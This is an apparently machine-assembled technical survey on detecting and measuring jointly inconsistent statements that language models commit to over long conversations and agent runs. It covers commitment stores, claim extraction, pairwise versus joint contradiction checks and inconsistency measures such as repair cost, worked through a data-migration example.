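# Measuring and repairing inconsistency in what language models commit to over long interactions

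## Commitments, beliefs and joint inconsistency

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on human ratings and connecting it to documents, search and other software. A conversation with the assistant can last hundreds of turns, and so can an agent run, in which the model works through a task step by step on its own. The model makes many statements during these interactions about the facts of a project, its own work and what will happen next. Users and other programs that take the model's output as input rely on these statements in combination.

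Some of the statements a model makes over a long interaction are jointly inconsistent, meaning they cannot all be true. Suppose an assistant is helping a company plan a data migration. It first says the migration will happen on Friday, later that a Friday migration requires the backup to be finished by Thursday, and later still that the backup will not be finished by Thursday. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three, so a manager who plans around all of them is relying on at least one falsehood.

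Conflicts like this are hard to catch in a long interaction. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) lists what a modern assistant may have to work from: instructions, user preferences, project history, retrieved passages, tool outputs, plans and earlier decisions. As this material grows, the system has to summarise some of it and drop some, and the statement that would expose a conflict may be lost. Keeping everything does not solve the problem. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) points out that answering a question such as "why did we reject approach A?" requires tracking what depended on what, even when every relevant remark is still in the context. It cites an experiment with more than 200,000 simulated conversations, in which performance was on average 39% lower over several turns than in a single turn, and models failed to revise wrong assumptions that later turns contradicted.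 The 39% figure measures the drop in task performance, not how often the models contradicted themselves.

### What a speaker can be held to

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the study of argument. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that a speaker who has to stay consistent needs a store of earlier statements, which he called a commitment store, and must check that each new statement can be added without making the store inconsistent. In a passage quoted in *A dialogue model of belief*, Hamblin adds that the store "need not correspond with his real beliefs". He wrote of what a person accepts because "believes" suggested mental states, and he wanted something that others could determine from the conversation.

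For a language model, a commitment is a statement the model has made and that others can hold it to until the model withdraws it, whatever the model may believe internally. The commitment store contains the commitments in force at a given point in the interaction.

Dialogue theorists specify how a commitment store changes using rules like those of a game. *A dialogue model of belief* describes a simple system in which stating S adds S to the speaker's store and saying "no commitment S" deletes it. Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, describes another of Hamblin's moves, "Resolve A", which is used to ask a speaker committed to both A and not-A to clarify his position. These rules don't guarantee that a store is consistent. In the systems that *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) examines, an inconsistency becomes an issue only when another participant notices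 it and demands a resolution, as is usually also the case between an assistant and its user.

Commitments also differ in what they oblige the speaker to do. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe separate assertions from concessions in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). Yamada explains the difference in *Dynamic Logic of Propositional Commitments* (2012) by saying that someone who asserts p must defend it on request, while someone who concedes p need only let the other party use it in argument. An assistant that accepts a user's date for the sake of planning has conceded the date without vouching for it, which is plausibly a reason to give up the date sooner than something the assistant looked up and asserted.

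Researchers have already built such stores for language models. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), a claim or concession adds a statement to the speaker's store, and a retraction removes one. A separate model call judges whether a new statement repeats something already in the store.

Two papers use "commitment" in senses related to Hamblin's but different from it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is about agents' promises of actions that they have no means of carrying out. "The report will be in French" may well be a promise, but in Hamblin's sense it is a statement about the future, which can be true or false and can conflict with other statements. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* uses "semantic commitment" for anything that can change whether a later response is correct, including the user's preferences and safety limits as well as the model's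 own statements.

### Leaving belief open

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls those who ascribe mental states to the models inflationists and those who do not deflationists. A parallel dispute concerns whether chatbots assert anything, since on a common view an assertion requires a belief and an intention to express it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) answers that one may concede that chatbots lack both and call their output "quasi-assertion". That concession alone does not show that quasi-assertion is an inhuman form of communication.

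A commitment store can be used while these disputes continue, because everything in it is on the record. Software engineers recognized this advantage well before language models. *A dialogue model of belief* describes an early rule for communicating programs, under which agent A could tell agent B something only if A believed it and could establish that B did not. Because a programmer may be unable to determine what A believes, let alone what A believes about B, many researchers switched to commitments.

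Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, take the same approach with current models. They look at whether a model endorses a proposition, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it, and note that their argument does not depend on settling whether models have beliefs. They took five well-established propositions, among them that 2 + 2 = 4, and challenged sixteen models in conversation without offering specific counterevidence. They found conversations in which models reversed or suspended these commitments, though some newer models held out longer. The result concerns what models will stand by under pressure and, as they acknowledge, leaves open what happens inside the models.

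A commitment store alone can establish that a model's statements are jointly inconsistent, but not that the model lied. Lying means stating something one believes to be false, and the store does not record beliefs.

### Whether coherence is required of a model

A conflict in the store is a fact about the transcript, but whether it is also a failing in the model depends on the model, according to Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) in *Are Language Models Rational?*. They first distinguish between being irrational and being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because he falls short of a norm that applies to him, whereas a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it.

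Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of coherence do not apply to purely pre-trained models, which have only been trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a large body of text. They reason that beliefs are meant to be true, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. A pre-trained model's internal states are meant to help it match the text. Even if the model contained an accurate picture of the world, the accuracy would be useful only as an aid to prediction. The text also contradicts itself, so a model that learned it faithfully would contradict itself too. Humans, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

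Further training can give a language model internal states that count as beliefs. When human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they help the model answer truthfully. Truth then becomes part of the function of those states, which is why they can count as beliefs. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so beliefs that are supposed to be true are also supposed to be consistent.

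The argument has weaknesses, several of which Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. Raters reward what they believe is true, so the link to truth is weaker than would be ideal for the argument. The paper also assumes without argument that the models' internal states represent the world. And the conclusion covers only beliefs held at the same time. Hofweber and colleagues think many current models are not yet subject to norms about changing beliefs in response to evidence, because it is unclear what evidence is for a language model. In a long interaction, this gap is less serious for commitments than for beliefs, because the transcript includes user corrections and tool outputs, and one can check whether later statements take account of them.

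A companion paper with four of the same authors is more doubtful. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, discuss attempts to change individual facts in a trained model, and four of their twelve open problems concern the assumption that the model has beliefs to edit:

- The model may be a simulator of the many people who wrote its training text, with no single set of beliefs of its own.
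- It may be more like a database, in which case any inconsistency is the fault of the people who built it.
- Nothing in its training need have taught it to revise beliefs, since both the text and the raters' labels are static.
- It has two channels for expressing uncertainty, the probabilities it assigns to words and the words themselves, and nobody knows which one carries its degree of belief.

Hase and colleagues do not think these worries are decisive. Training on human ratings pushes a model towards a somewhat coherent worldview, and models sometimes learn more readily from the more reliable of two sources. But when an edited model gives inconsistent answers, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the editing method, the model's inability to stay consistent, or faithful reproduction of inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues face the same ambiguity with unedited models, and think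 separating the causes will require training models on text whose coherence the experimenters control.

More recent evidence supports describing language models as having beliefs, at least when the models are strong. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model about 500 cases in three domains: kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments. They worded the request 16 different ways for each case, sometimes asking for a probability and sometimes for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether they could infer a single number for each case from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest. They interpret this number as the model's degree of belief. The predictions ranked the outputs correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but much less often for weaker ones.

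This is evidence against the view that a capable model's answers are incoherent and determined by the wording of each prompt. But the test covers one yes-or-no unknown at a time, with each request made separately. A model could pass it for the date of the migration, and again for the state of the backup, and still assert statements about the two that cannot all be true. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred beliefs shift as a model reasons, so it can be useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running instance from those of the underlying model. A commitment store fits this distinction well because it belongs to one interaction.

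Conflicts among a model's commitments are worth measuring even if the debate over whether models have beliefs remains unsettled. If models are databases, their users still need the entries to be jointly true. The debate does affect how a conflict is explained, and therefore whether to correct the model or the text in its context.

### Entailment, explosion and minimal conflicts

Defining a conflict precisely requires a little logic. Here is the migration assistant's store with three more statements added. The letters f, b, c and d stand for simple statements, ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".

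| Label | Commitment | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | The migration is on Friday. | f |
| M2 | If the migration is on Friday, the backup is finished by Thursday. | f → b |
| M3 | The backup is not finished by Thursday. | ¬b |
| M4 | Client data stays in the EU. | c |
| M5 | Client data does not stay in the EU. | ¬c |
| M6 | The report will be in French. | d |

A set of statements entails a statement p if p is true in every possible situation in which all the set's members are true. M1 and M2 together entail b. A set is consistent if all its members are true in at least one possible situation, and jointly inconsistent otherwise. M1, M2 and M3 are jointly inconsistent because M3 contradicts b.

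In classical logic, an inconsistent set entails every statement. Logicians call this explosion, and the proof, which *Dialethic Dialogue* sets out in its general form, takes only a few steps. From M4 we have c. If c is true, then "c or ¬d" is also true, since an "or" statement needs only one true part. M5 rules out c, so ¬d must be true, meaning the report will not be in French. The dispute over client data has no bearing on the report's language, and the same steps could also prove that the report will be in Welsh.

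Explosion makes it important to decide what the store contains. Theorists of belief change, who study how a body of beliefs should respond to new information, distinguish a belief set, which contains everything that follows from it, from a belief base, which is a finite list of explicitly held statements not closed under logical consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) notes that there is only one inconsistent belief set, the whole language, but many inconsistent belief bases. If the store contained everything that follows from M1 to M6, it would therefore be identical to any other inconsistent belief set.

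Closure can still be defended. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a belief set represents what someone is committed to believing, which goes beyond what the person actually believes. Yamada also finds closure unproblematic for commitments, arguing that rational speakers should withdraw something when what they have said has unwanted consequences. He accepts that an agent who asserts both p and ¬p is therefore committed to every proposition. Hamblin's definition, by contrast, extends a speaker's commitments only to what clearly follows from the statements the speaker has made or agreed to. For measurement, the practical course is to store the explicit statements and work out their consequences when a question calls for them.

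The explicit list also records which statements were made and which only follow from others, and this matters when a statement is withdrawn. The lists {f, f → b} and {f, b} have the same consequences. But if the migration is called off and f is removed, the first list no longer implies that the backup will be done by Thursday, while the second still contains b. In belief change theory, giving up a statement without asserting its negation is called contraction. Girle (1997), in *Belief Sets and Commitment Stores*, argues that contraction is essentially the same process as withdrawing a commitment in a dialogue, so results about it should carry over to conversations.

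With an explicit list one can also say where the trouble is. A minimal inconsistent subset is a jointly inconsistent group that becomes consistent if any one member is removed. The migration store has two:

- {M1, M2, M3}. Without M1 the other two are true if there is no Friday migration and no Thursday backup. Without M2 the migration can go ahead on Friday with no backup, and without M3 the backup can simply be finished on time.
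- {M4, M5}. Either statement is consistent by itself.

M6 is in neither, even though explosion let us derive its negation above. Of the fifteen pairs among the six statements, only M4 and M5 conflict, so a check that compares statements two at a time would miss the problem with the backup.

Restoring consistency requires removing at least one statement from every minimal inconsistent subset. The removed statements form a hitting set, and the smallest hitting sets here contain one of M1, M2 and M3 and one of M4 and M5. There are six such pairs, and removing any one pair leaves four statements that can all be true together. Logic alone does not determine which pair to remove. M3 may be a fresh report from the backup system and M1 a guess from the first day, or the other way round, so choosing a pair also requires rules for changing commitments.

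It is also not obvious which number should measure this store's inconsistency. The store has two minimal conflicts, five of its six statements are involved in at least one of them, and withdrawing two statements would repair it. A developer who wants to compare assistants, or train one to keep its statements consistent, has to choose a measure and a repair procedure. An assistant can also be perfectly consistent by committing to nothing, and Hase and colleagues warn that an agent should not put all its effort into coherence at the expense of its other goals. The question is which measures and repair operations work as metrics despite these problems, and which are safe to use as training targets.

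## From a transcript to a set of commitments

The six statements in the table of migration commitments are tidier than what an assistant would usually say in a real conversation. It might say "we're on for Friday, then" near the start, add fifty turns later that "this only works if they finish the backup the day before", and eventually report that "it won't be done by then". Before anyone can test these remarks for joint inconsistency, a program has to find them, work out what "this", "it" and "then" refer to, and record when the assistant said them. Researchers call this step claim extraction and usually use a second language model for it.

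### Extracting the statements

Most extraction methods come from fact-checking, where a program splits a long answer into claims and looks up evidence for each one. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a system called Claimify that works in four steps:

1. Split the answer into sentences, and give each sentence some of the neighbouring text as context.
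2. Keep the parts of each sentence that evidence could verify, and drop the rest.
3. Resolve unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and grammar that allows two readings. If readers would probably not agree on the meaning, drop the whole sentence.
4. Rewrite what remains as claims that make sense on their own, with brackets around anything inferred from the context.

In tests on answers from Microsoft Copilot, with GPT-4o doing the extraction, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the source text, and together they captured about 88% of the verifiable information. A second method's claims followed from the text just as often but captured only 56% of that information. A third method captured 92%, but 11% of its claims did not follow from the text. Both kinds of error matter for a commitment store, since a missing statement can hide a real conflict and an invented one can create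 a false conflict.

A claim can also follow from the text but mislead because it has lost its context. Suppose the assistant said that European clients' data stays in the EU and that one American client's data does not. An extractor that shortens these remarks to M4 and M5 creates a false contradiction. Metropolitansky and Larson test for lost context by writing a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searching for evidence on both versions, and checking whether the verdict changes. About 80% of Claimify's claims passed. The corresponding test for a commitment store would be whether the extra context changes which other statements the claim conflicts with.

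Fact-checking extractors need some adjustment for this purpose. They drop statements that evidence cannot verify, which may include plans and requirements such as M2. They can also drop an ambiguous sentence without much harm to fact-checking, but a commitment store may need that sentence. The prompt in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, is more suitable. It covers statements that could contradict others, including those that establish time frames, sequences and dependencies, and excludes opinions and questions. But it caps the list at fifteen statements, so in a long interaction one would have to run it turn by turn.

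Language models also tend to correct text as they copy it, which may remove contradictions from the transcript. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore uses an extraction prompt that requires each claim to be copied exactly as written, even if it is implausible or contradictory. This requirement conflicts with resolving pronouns, which involves some rewriting. Claimify's brackets are a reasonable compromise because they separate the model's own words from the extractor's additions.

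Claims have no natural size. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into one claim per state, and then into smaller ones such as "California exists". For this reason, they do not evaluate how finely claims are split, but the choice affects any measure that counts statements. If the assistant says that the migration and the audit are both on Friday and then withdraws the audit date, it has withdrawn either half a statement or a whole one, depending on the extractor. Anyone comparing two assistants has to extract claims from both in the same way.

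### Formulas or plain language

Each entry in the store should also record the speaker, the turn, the time the statement is about, and any conditions attached to it. Recording whether the assistant asserted the statement or only accepted it from the user is also useful. The remaining choice is whether to translate the entries into logical formulas or leave them in plain language.

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) translates a model's answers into logical formulas. The model answers several related questions about one set of premises, each time saying that a statement follows from the premises, that the premises contradict it, or that its truth is unknown. An answer of "follows" adds the statement to the store as a formula, "contradicts" adds its negation, and "unknown" adds nothing. A solver then checks whether the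 formulas in the store can all be true together.

The solver's verdict is reliable only if the formulas are right. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) keeps the claims in plain language and asks a language model whether a group of them can all be true. This avoids errors in translating claims into formulas, but the model can be wrong, can change its answer with the wording of the prompt, and may get worse as the group grows. Formulas seem better where the subject is narrow enough to fix a vocabulary in advance, as with dates, capacities and access rights. For open-ended conversation, plain language is probably the only practical option at the moment.

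### Which commitments are in force

Suppose a model writes, "I said Friday earlier, but the vendor has moved us to Monday." A program that kept both dates would report a contradiction, and the model would score worse for correcting itself than for repeating an outdated plan. The program should therefore count only commitments in force, meaning those the model has not withdrawn or replaced.

*AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from evidence to explanations, applies a similar rule to a model's reasoning steps. A step counts as an unresolved contradiction only if a later step contradicts it and the model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. An explicit correction counts as backtracking instead.

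If the assistant starts writing "Monday" with no explanation, M1 is still in force and conflicts with the new date. But if the user asked to move the migration and the assistant agreed, the request explains the change, and the new date replaces the old one even if the assistant never says "I withdraw Friday".

Some apparent reversals only reflect a change in the facts over time. "The backup isn't finished" on Tuesday and "the backup is finished" on Thursday can both be true, and the extractor needs the date each statement refers to in order to distinguish this from a contradiction. M3 avoids this problem because it contains its own deadline.

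It makes sense to mark withdrawn statements and keep them on file so that they can be counted. An assistant that retracted every statement a turn after making it would have a perfectly consistent store but would be useless for planning, so any consistency score has to appear with the number of withdrawals.

### Hypotheticals, roles, quotations and hedges

An assistant is not committed to every clause it writes. "Suppose the backup fails; then we migrate on Monday" commits it to a conditional, but not to either of the conditional's parts. If the extractor drops the "suppose", it records a failed backup and a Monday migration, neither of which the assistant asserted. The same mistake with M2 would produce "the backup is finished by Thursday", which directly contradicts M3 even if the company has called off the migration.

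In role-play the assistant speaks for a character, so if the user asks it to play a suspicious client who insists that the data will leave the EU, that claim does not conflict with M4. The simplest treatment is to give the character its own store of commitments. The character can still contradict itself, like a chatbot in one test that claimed to be a stay-at-home mom and soon afterwards said it had no kids yet. This treatment is harder to apply when a character gives real advice or the assistant drops the role without saying so.

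Quotation raises a similar problem. "The vendor says the backup will be done by Thursday" commits the assistant to the claim that the vendor said so. If the assistant then schedules work around that date, it has arguably also accepted that the backup will be done by then. Sometimes the grammar doesn't settle whose view a sentence reports. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence in which John emphasized the support he had received, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The point about mentorship could be John's or the writer's.

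Hedges are probably the hardest case. *NRR-Phi* (2026) looks at how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude interpreted 28 English sentences. The models proposed an average of 3.25 readings for sentences expressing knowledge or uncertainty, with labels such as "assertion" and "hedge", and about 2.2 for sentences containing an ambiguous word. Nobody checked whether the readings were correct, but the counts suggest that extractors will disagree about how much a hedged sentence commits the speaker to.

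A conflict can depend on a small qualifier. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for automated judges, has an assistant contradict itself by changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors". An extractor that records both as "a factor" loses the difference. The two descriptions are logically compatible, since the primary factor can be one of several, but they conflict in what a listener would take them to imply. Whoever builds the store has to decide whether to hold the model to such implications, and a solver will not find them unless someone writes them as formulas.

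### How extraction errors add up

Salla and colleagues had two annotators check a sample of extracted commitments, and the annotators judged about 93% correct. This figure is approximate because the paper describes 25 cases in each of four domains but tabulates 40. Half of the failures they list involved stray variables from complicated premises. Most of the others left out something the model's reasoning had established, and one got the polarity of a hypothetical question wrong.

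A joint test needs the whole set of claims to be extracted correctly. If errors are independent, an extractor with 93% accuracy per claim has about a 23% chance (0.93^20) of extracting 20 claims without a mistake. For 200 claims, the chance is practically zero, and the expected number of mistakes is about 14. To get all 20 claims right nine times out of ten, an extractor would need about 99.5% accuracy per claim.

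Real extraction errors are correlated. An extractor that mistakes which backup "it" refers to will probably do so several times in a row. At the same average accuracy, more sets of commitments would contain no errors than if errors were independent, and the faulty sets would contain more mistakes.

Larger conflicts are also easier to miss, because every statement in them has to be extracted correctly. At 93% accuracy per statement, extraction gets both statements in a two-statement conflict right about 86% of the time, all three in the backup conflict about 80% of the time, and all ten in a ten-statement conflict less than half the time.

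Salla and colleagues report that every extraction failure in their sample made the system fall back to "unknown". They consider this conservative, and it does prevent false alarms. But removing a commitment can only make a set easier to satisfy, so the fallback can also make an inconsistent set look consistent. Checking each reported conflict against the transcript has the same limitation, because it removes false alarms but cannot recover conflicts the extractor lost.

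### Comparing statements in pairs

The oldest way to find contradictions in a list of statements is to compare them two at a time. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers had built large datasets of labelled sentence pairs for this task, and by 2020 they were applying models trained on them to chatbots.

In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) built DECODE, a dataset for detecting contradictions in dialogue. They asked crowd workers to continue a conversation so that its last message contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. This produced 17,713 contradictory dialogues, to which they added an equal number without contradictions. They compared two kinds of detector. One took the whole conversation as input. The other paired the last message with each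 earlier message by the same speaker, estimated the probability of contradiction for each pair, and took the highest.

The whole-conversation detector was more accurate than the pairwise method on dialogues like those it had trained on (97% against 93%), but less accurate on conversations between people and chatbots (70% against 85%). Nie and colleagues also removed contradictions by deleting the earlier messages that the last one contradicted. A whole-conversation detector correctly found no contradiction in 34% of these cases, compared with 78% for the pairwise method. This suggests that it had learned what a contradictory last message tends to look like, without comparing that message to the earlier ones.

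These tests contained equal numbers of contradictory and consistent dialogues. In the raw chatbot conversations, only 381 of 8,933 messages (about 4%) were contradictions. The pairwise detector caught 74% of them, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so it raised about 1,180 alarms to find 283 contradictions.

The detector's average scores were more reliable than its individual flags. Across chatbots, its mean score correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found. The agreement weakened when Nie and colleagues used the detector to pick the best of 40 candidate replies. The share of replies that the detector flagged fell from 29% to 1%, while the share that people judged contradictory fell only from 32% to 26%. The researchers had expected the detector's figure to be too low, because it both chose and graded the replies.

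### Checking against an accumulated graph

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) compares each new statement with a running record of the conversation. After every turn, a language model breaks the text into triples such as "skipping breakfast – slows – metabolism" and adds them to a graph. Each triple has a turn number and several labels. One gives the aspect of the subject it describes, such as an effect or a quantity. Another separates statements from advice and hypotheses. A third marks whether the subject can have only one value of this kind, like a birthplace, or several, like favourite foods. The system merges entities whose names are close enough in meaning, so that later remarks attach to the right entity.

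The contradiction check does not use a language model. It compares new triples with old ones through fixed rules, in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies assigns a confidence:

| Rule | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One relation is negated and the other is not | "slows" and "has no effect on" | 0.95 |
| The relations are opposites | "increases" and "decreases" | 0.88 |
| The numbers differ | three dogs and one dog | 0.92 |
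| A single-valued property gets two values | two birthplaces | higher the less alike the values are |

Further rules prevent comparisons that make no sense, and a last one penalises looser differences in meaning. The coherence score of a turn is one minus the highest confidence found for a contradiction. In the paper's worked example, an assistant says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism, then says three turns later that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The negation rule applies, coherence falls to 0.05, and the system caps the turn's overall score at 0.40 even though the answer is relevant. It also reports the two conflicting triples and the rule that applied, so that a person can check.

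Shil and Samui compared SKG-Eval with a GPT-4o judge given the full history. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, SKG-Eval's session scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, against 0.61 for the judge. When they replaced SKG-Eval's rules with a natural language inference model, the correlation fell to 0.65. But the scores and the ratings both cover relevance as well as consistency, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well SKG-Eval detects contradictions.

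Shil and Samui also built a direct test of six short conversations. SKG-Eval averaged 79.8 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and the judge averaged 60.4. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they designed each conversation around one of the system's mechanisms. In one, the expected result is a strong penalty when a speaker who washes dirty dishes also sweeps the kitchen floor, though these actions don't contradict each other.

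The system has a filter for changes of mind. If the user's message contains a word such as "change", "replace" or "instead", the filter sets aside the old triples that the request affects, as when a user moves the migration to Monday. Because the filter takes only the user's message as input, the system can still score an assistant's correction of its own mistake as a contradiction.

The method can also mistake hypotheticals for statements. The paper's printed extraction prompt omits the label that should separate the two, and the negation and opposites rules run before the check that uses this label. Extraction was the most common source of failure overall.

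SKG-Eval stores every triple but compares each new triple with only one old triple at a time. It has no step that combines "the migration is on Friday" with "a Friday migration requires the backup" to reach a conclusion about Thursday. If it flagged M2 and M3 because one requires a finished backup and the other denies that there is one, that would be a false alarm. The two are compatible if there is no Friday migration.

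### Why pairs are not enough

No pairwise detector, however good, can find the conflict among M1, M2 and M3, because the set contains no contradictory pair.

He and colleagues prove that such sets exist at every scale. In terms of the migration, their proof starts with N servers that need maintenance and N − 1 time slots, where N is at least 3. For every pair of servers, the assistant claims that the two get different slots, which makes N(N − 1)/2 claims. Any two of these claims can be true together using only two slots. If the claims have a server in common, that server takes one slot and the other two servers share the second. If they have no server in common, each pair is split between the two slots. But all the claims together require N different slots, and there are only N − 1.

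Checking larger groups of claims does not solve the problem. Suppose there are five servers and four slots, and the assistant has said of each pair of servers that the two do not share a slot. These ten claims cannot all be true, but if the assistant drops any one of them, that pair can share a slot and everything fits. The ten claims therefore form a single minimal inconsistent subset, and a program that checked every group of nine would find nothing wrong.

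He and colleagues' second construction needs fewer claims. Imagine a row of servers, each with a setting that is on or off. The assistant says of each server after the first whether its setting is the same as its neighbour's or the opposite, and finally that the last server has the same setting as the first. Following the row from the start, each "opposite" flips the setting, so the claims can all be true only if the number of "opposite" claims is even. In symbols, let zᵢ be the setting of server i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the assistant says "opposite" and 0 if it says "same". The claims are

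zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ ⊕ xᵢ for i = 1, …, N, and zₙ₊₁ = z₁ with n = N,

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The set is consistent exactly when x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x_N = 0. Changing any one "same" to "opposite" reverses the verdict, so a program that has overlooked a single claim knows nothing about the consistency of the set. Computer scientists call this a parity function. He and colleagues cite evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have difficulty with such functions, though they caution that this does not prove a limit on language models used as judges.

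Conflicts of this kind also arise in ordinary answers. If a model says that A happened before B, B before C, and C before A, any two of its answers are compatible, but all three can't be true. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked twelve models to order events and places two at a time, and measured how many answers contradicted an overall order fitted to them. On one set of 20 items to be ordered by date, the inconsistency score was about 4% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 23% for the much smaller Qwen2-7B. Part of this is conflict between two answers, because they asked about each pair in both directions. The models are now old, but the test still works and needs no answer key.

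Pairwise checking also requires many comparisons. Thirty claims make 435 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of compatible pairs would raise about 50 false alarms on a consistent set of a hundred claims. Checking every group of three as well would add 161,700 comparisons and still miss the ten claims about the servers.

Pairwise detectors are still useful for finding direct contradictions like M4 and M5 and showing which statements are responsible. Certifying that a store is consistent requires testing the statements together, with a solver or a judge given the whole set. QXR, the repair method that He and colleagues propose, builds on such joint tests.

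### Why a yes-or-no verdict is not enough

Even a perfect joint test has a problem if it only reports whether the store is consistent. Suppose each new commitment has a 1% chance of conflicting with the store. A transcript then has a 0.99^n chance of being free of conflict after n commitments. The table shows this chance for three assistants with different conflict rates.

| Commitments | 0.5% chance of conflict each | 1% | 2% |
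|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 200 | 37% | 13% | 2% |
| 500 | 8% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

At 200 commitments, about 13% of the middle assistant's transcripts have no conflicts. At 500, nearly every transcript from all three assistants has at least one, even though one assistant creates conflicts four times as often as another. Real stores probably reach this point sooner, because a new statement has more to conflict with as the store grows.

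The share of consistent transcripts is informative for short tasks, such as the bundles of about five questions that Salla and colleagues use. But it is misleading for comparing assistants whose transcripts differ in length, because the one that says less will look more consistent.

The verdict is even less informative within a single transcript. Once a store becomes inconsistent, it stays inconsistent unless the model withdraws something. The migration store becomes inconsistent as soon as M3 is added, and the verdict would be the same if M4 and M5 had never conflicted or if fifty more contradictions followed.

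## Counting conflicts and the cost of removing them

An inconsistency measure assigns a number to a set of statements. The number is zero if the set is consistent and increases as the conflict gets worse. Parisi and Grant (2019), in *Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases*, trace the idea back more than 40 years, though researchers only began to study it systematically in the early 2000s. Their review includes five measures that depend only on which statements conflict with each other.

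### Five measures

The differences between the measures are easiest to see when two conflicts share a statement. Suppose the migration assistant makes two more commitments:

| Label | Commitment | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| M7 | If the migration is on Friday, the new servers are live by Thursday. | f → g |
| M8 | The new servers are not live by Thursday. | ¬g |

M1, M7 and M8 cannot all be true, so the store now has three minimal inconsistent subsets: {M1, M2, M3}, {M4, M5} and {M1, M7, M8}. K denotes the store, MI(K) the list of its minimal inconsistent subsets, and #X the number of members of X.

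| Measure | Formula | M1 to M6 | M1 to M8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic measure | 1 if K is inconsistent, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of conflicts | #MI(K) | 2 | 3 |
| Weighted number of conflicts | sum of 1/#X over every X in MI(K) | 5/6 | 7/6 |
| Statements involved | number of statements in at least one X in MI(K) | 5 | 7 |
| Repair cost | smallest #R such that K without R is consistent | 2 | 2 |

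The drastic measure is the yes-or-no verdict again, and only tells a developer which transcripts to open.

The number of conflicts is the number of separate problems a developer would have to explain. Its main weakness is that repetition inflates it. Long conversations contain restatements, and an extractor that does not recognise a restatement stores it as a new entry. If it stores M1, M2 and M3 in two wordings each, the one backup conflict becomes eight (2 × 2 × 2), because any wording of one conflicts with any wordings of the other two. With two wordings each, the ten claims about five servers, which conflict only as a whole, would produce 1,024 conflicts.

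The weighted number gives less weight to conflicts that involve more statements. M4 and M5 contribute 1/2, and the backup conflict contributes 1/3. The usual reason, given in *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (Thimm, 2015), is that a conflict is more obvious when it involves fewer statements.

A developer can use the number of statements involved in conflicts to see how much of the store might be wrong. A reviewer would have to read seven of the eight statements, all except M6, which is not part of any conflict.

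The repair cost is the smallest number of withdrawals that restores consistency. For M1 to M6, there are six ways to do this with two withdrawals. After M7 and M8 are added, only two ways remain, withdrawing M1 and M4 or withdrawing M1 and M5, because M1 is the only statement that the backup and server conflicts share.

*Comparison of SAT-Based and ASP-Based Algorithms for Inconsistency Measurement* (Kuhlmann, Gessler and colleagues, 2023) gives a second definition of the repair cost that makes it easier to interpret. Under this definition, the repair cost is the lowest number of false statements across all possible situations. A repair cost of 2 therefore means that at least two of the assistant's statements are false, whatever the facts about the migration are. The drastic measure can show only that at least one statement is false, and the other three measures do not directly give a minimum.

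The repair cost is also less sensitive to extraction errors than the number of conflicts. One missing, invented or garbled entry can change the repair cost by at most one, because a repair can always withdraw that entry, but the change in the number of conflicts has no such limit. If the extractor missed M1, the repair cost of the eight-statement store would fall from 2 to 1, while the number of conflicts would fall from 3 to 1.

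M7 and M8, however, made the store worse without changing the repair cost. An assistant that bases twenty plans on one wrong date has the same repair cost as one that bases a single plan on it. This is reasonable if the date is wrong. But if the client has confirmed the date, M1 has to stay, and the repair takes three withdrawals, one from each of the pairs M2 and M3, M7 and M8, and M4 and M5.

Parisi and Grant make a similar distinction for databases, treating the rules that the data must obey as irrefutable and blaming only the data entries for conflicts. A developer could protect confirmed dates and the user's requirements in the same way.

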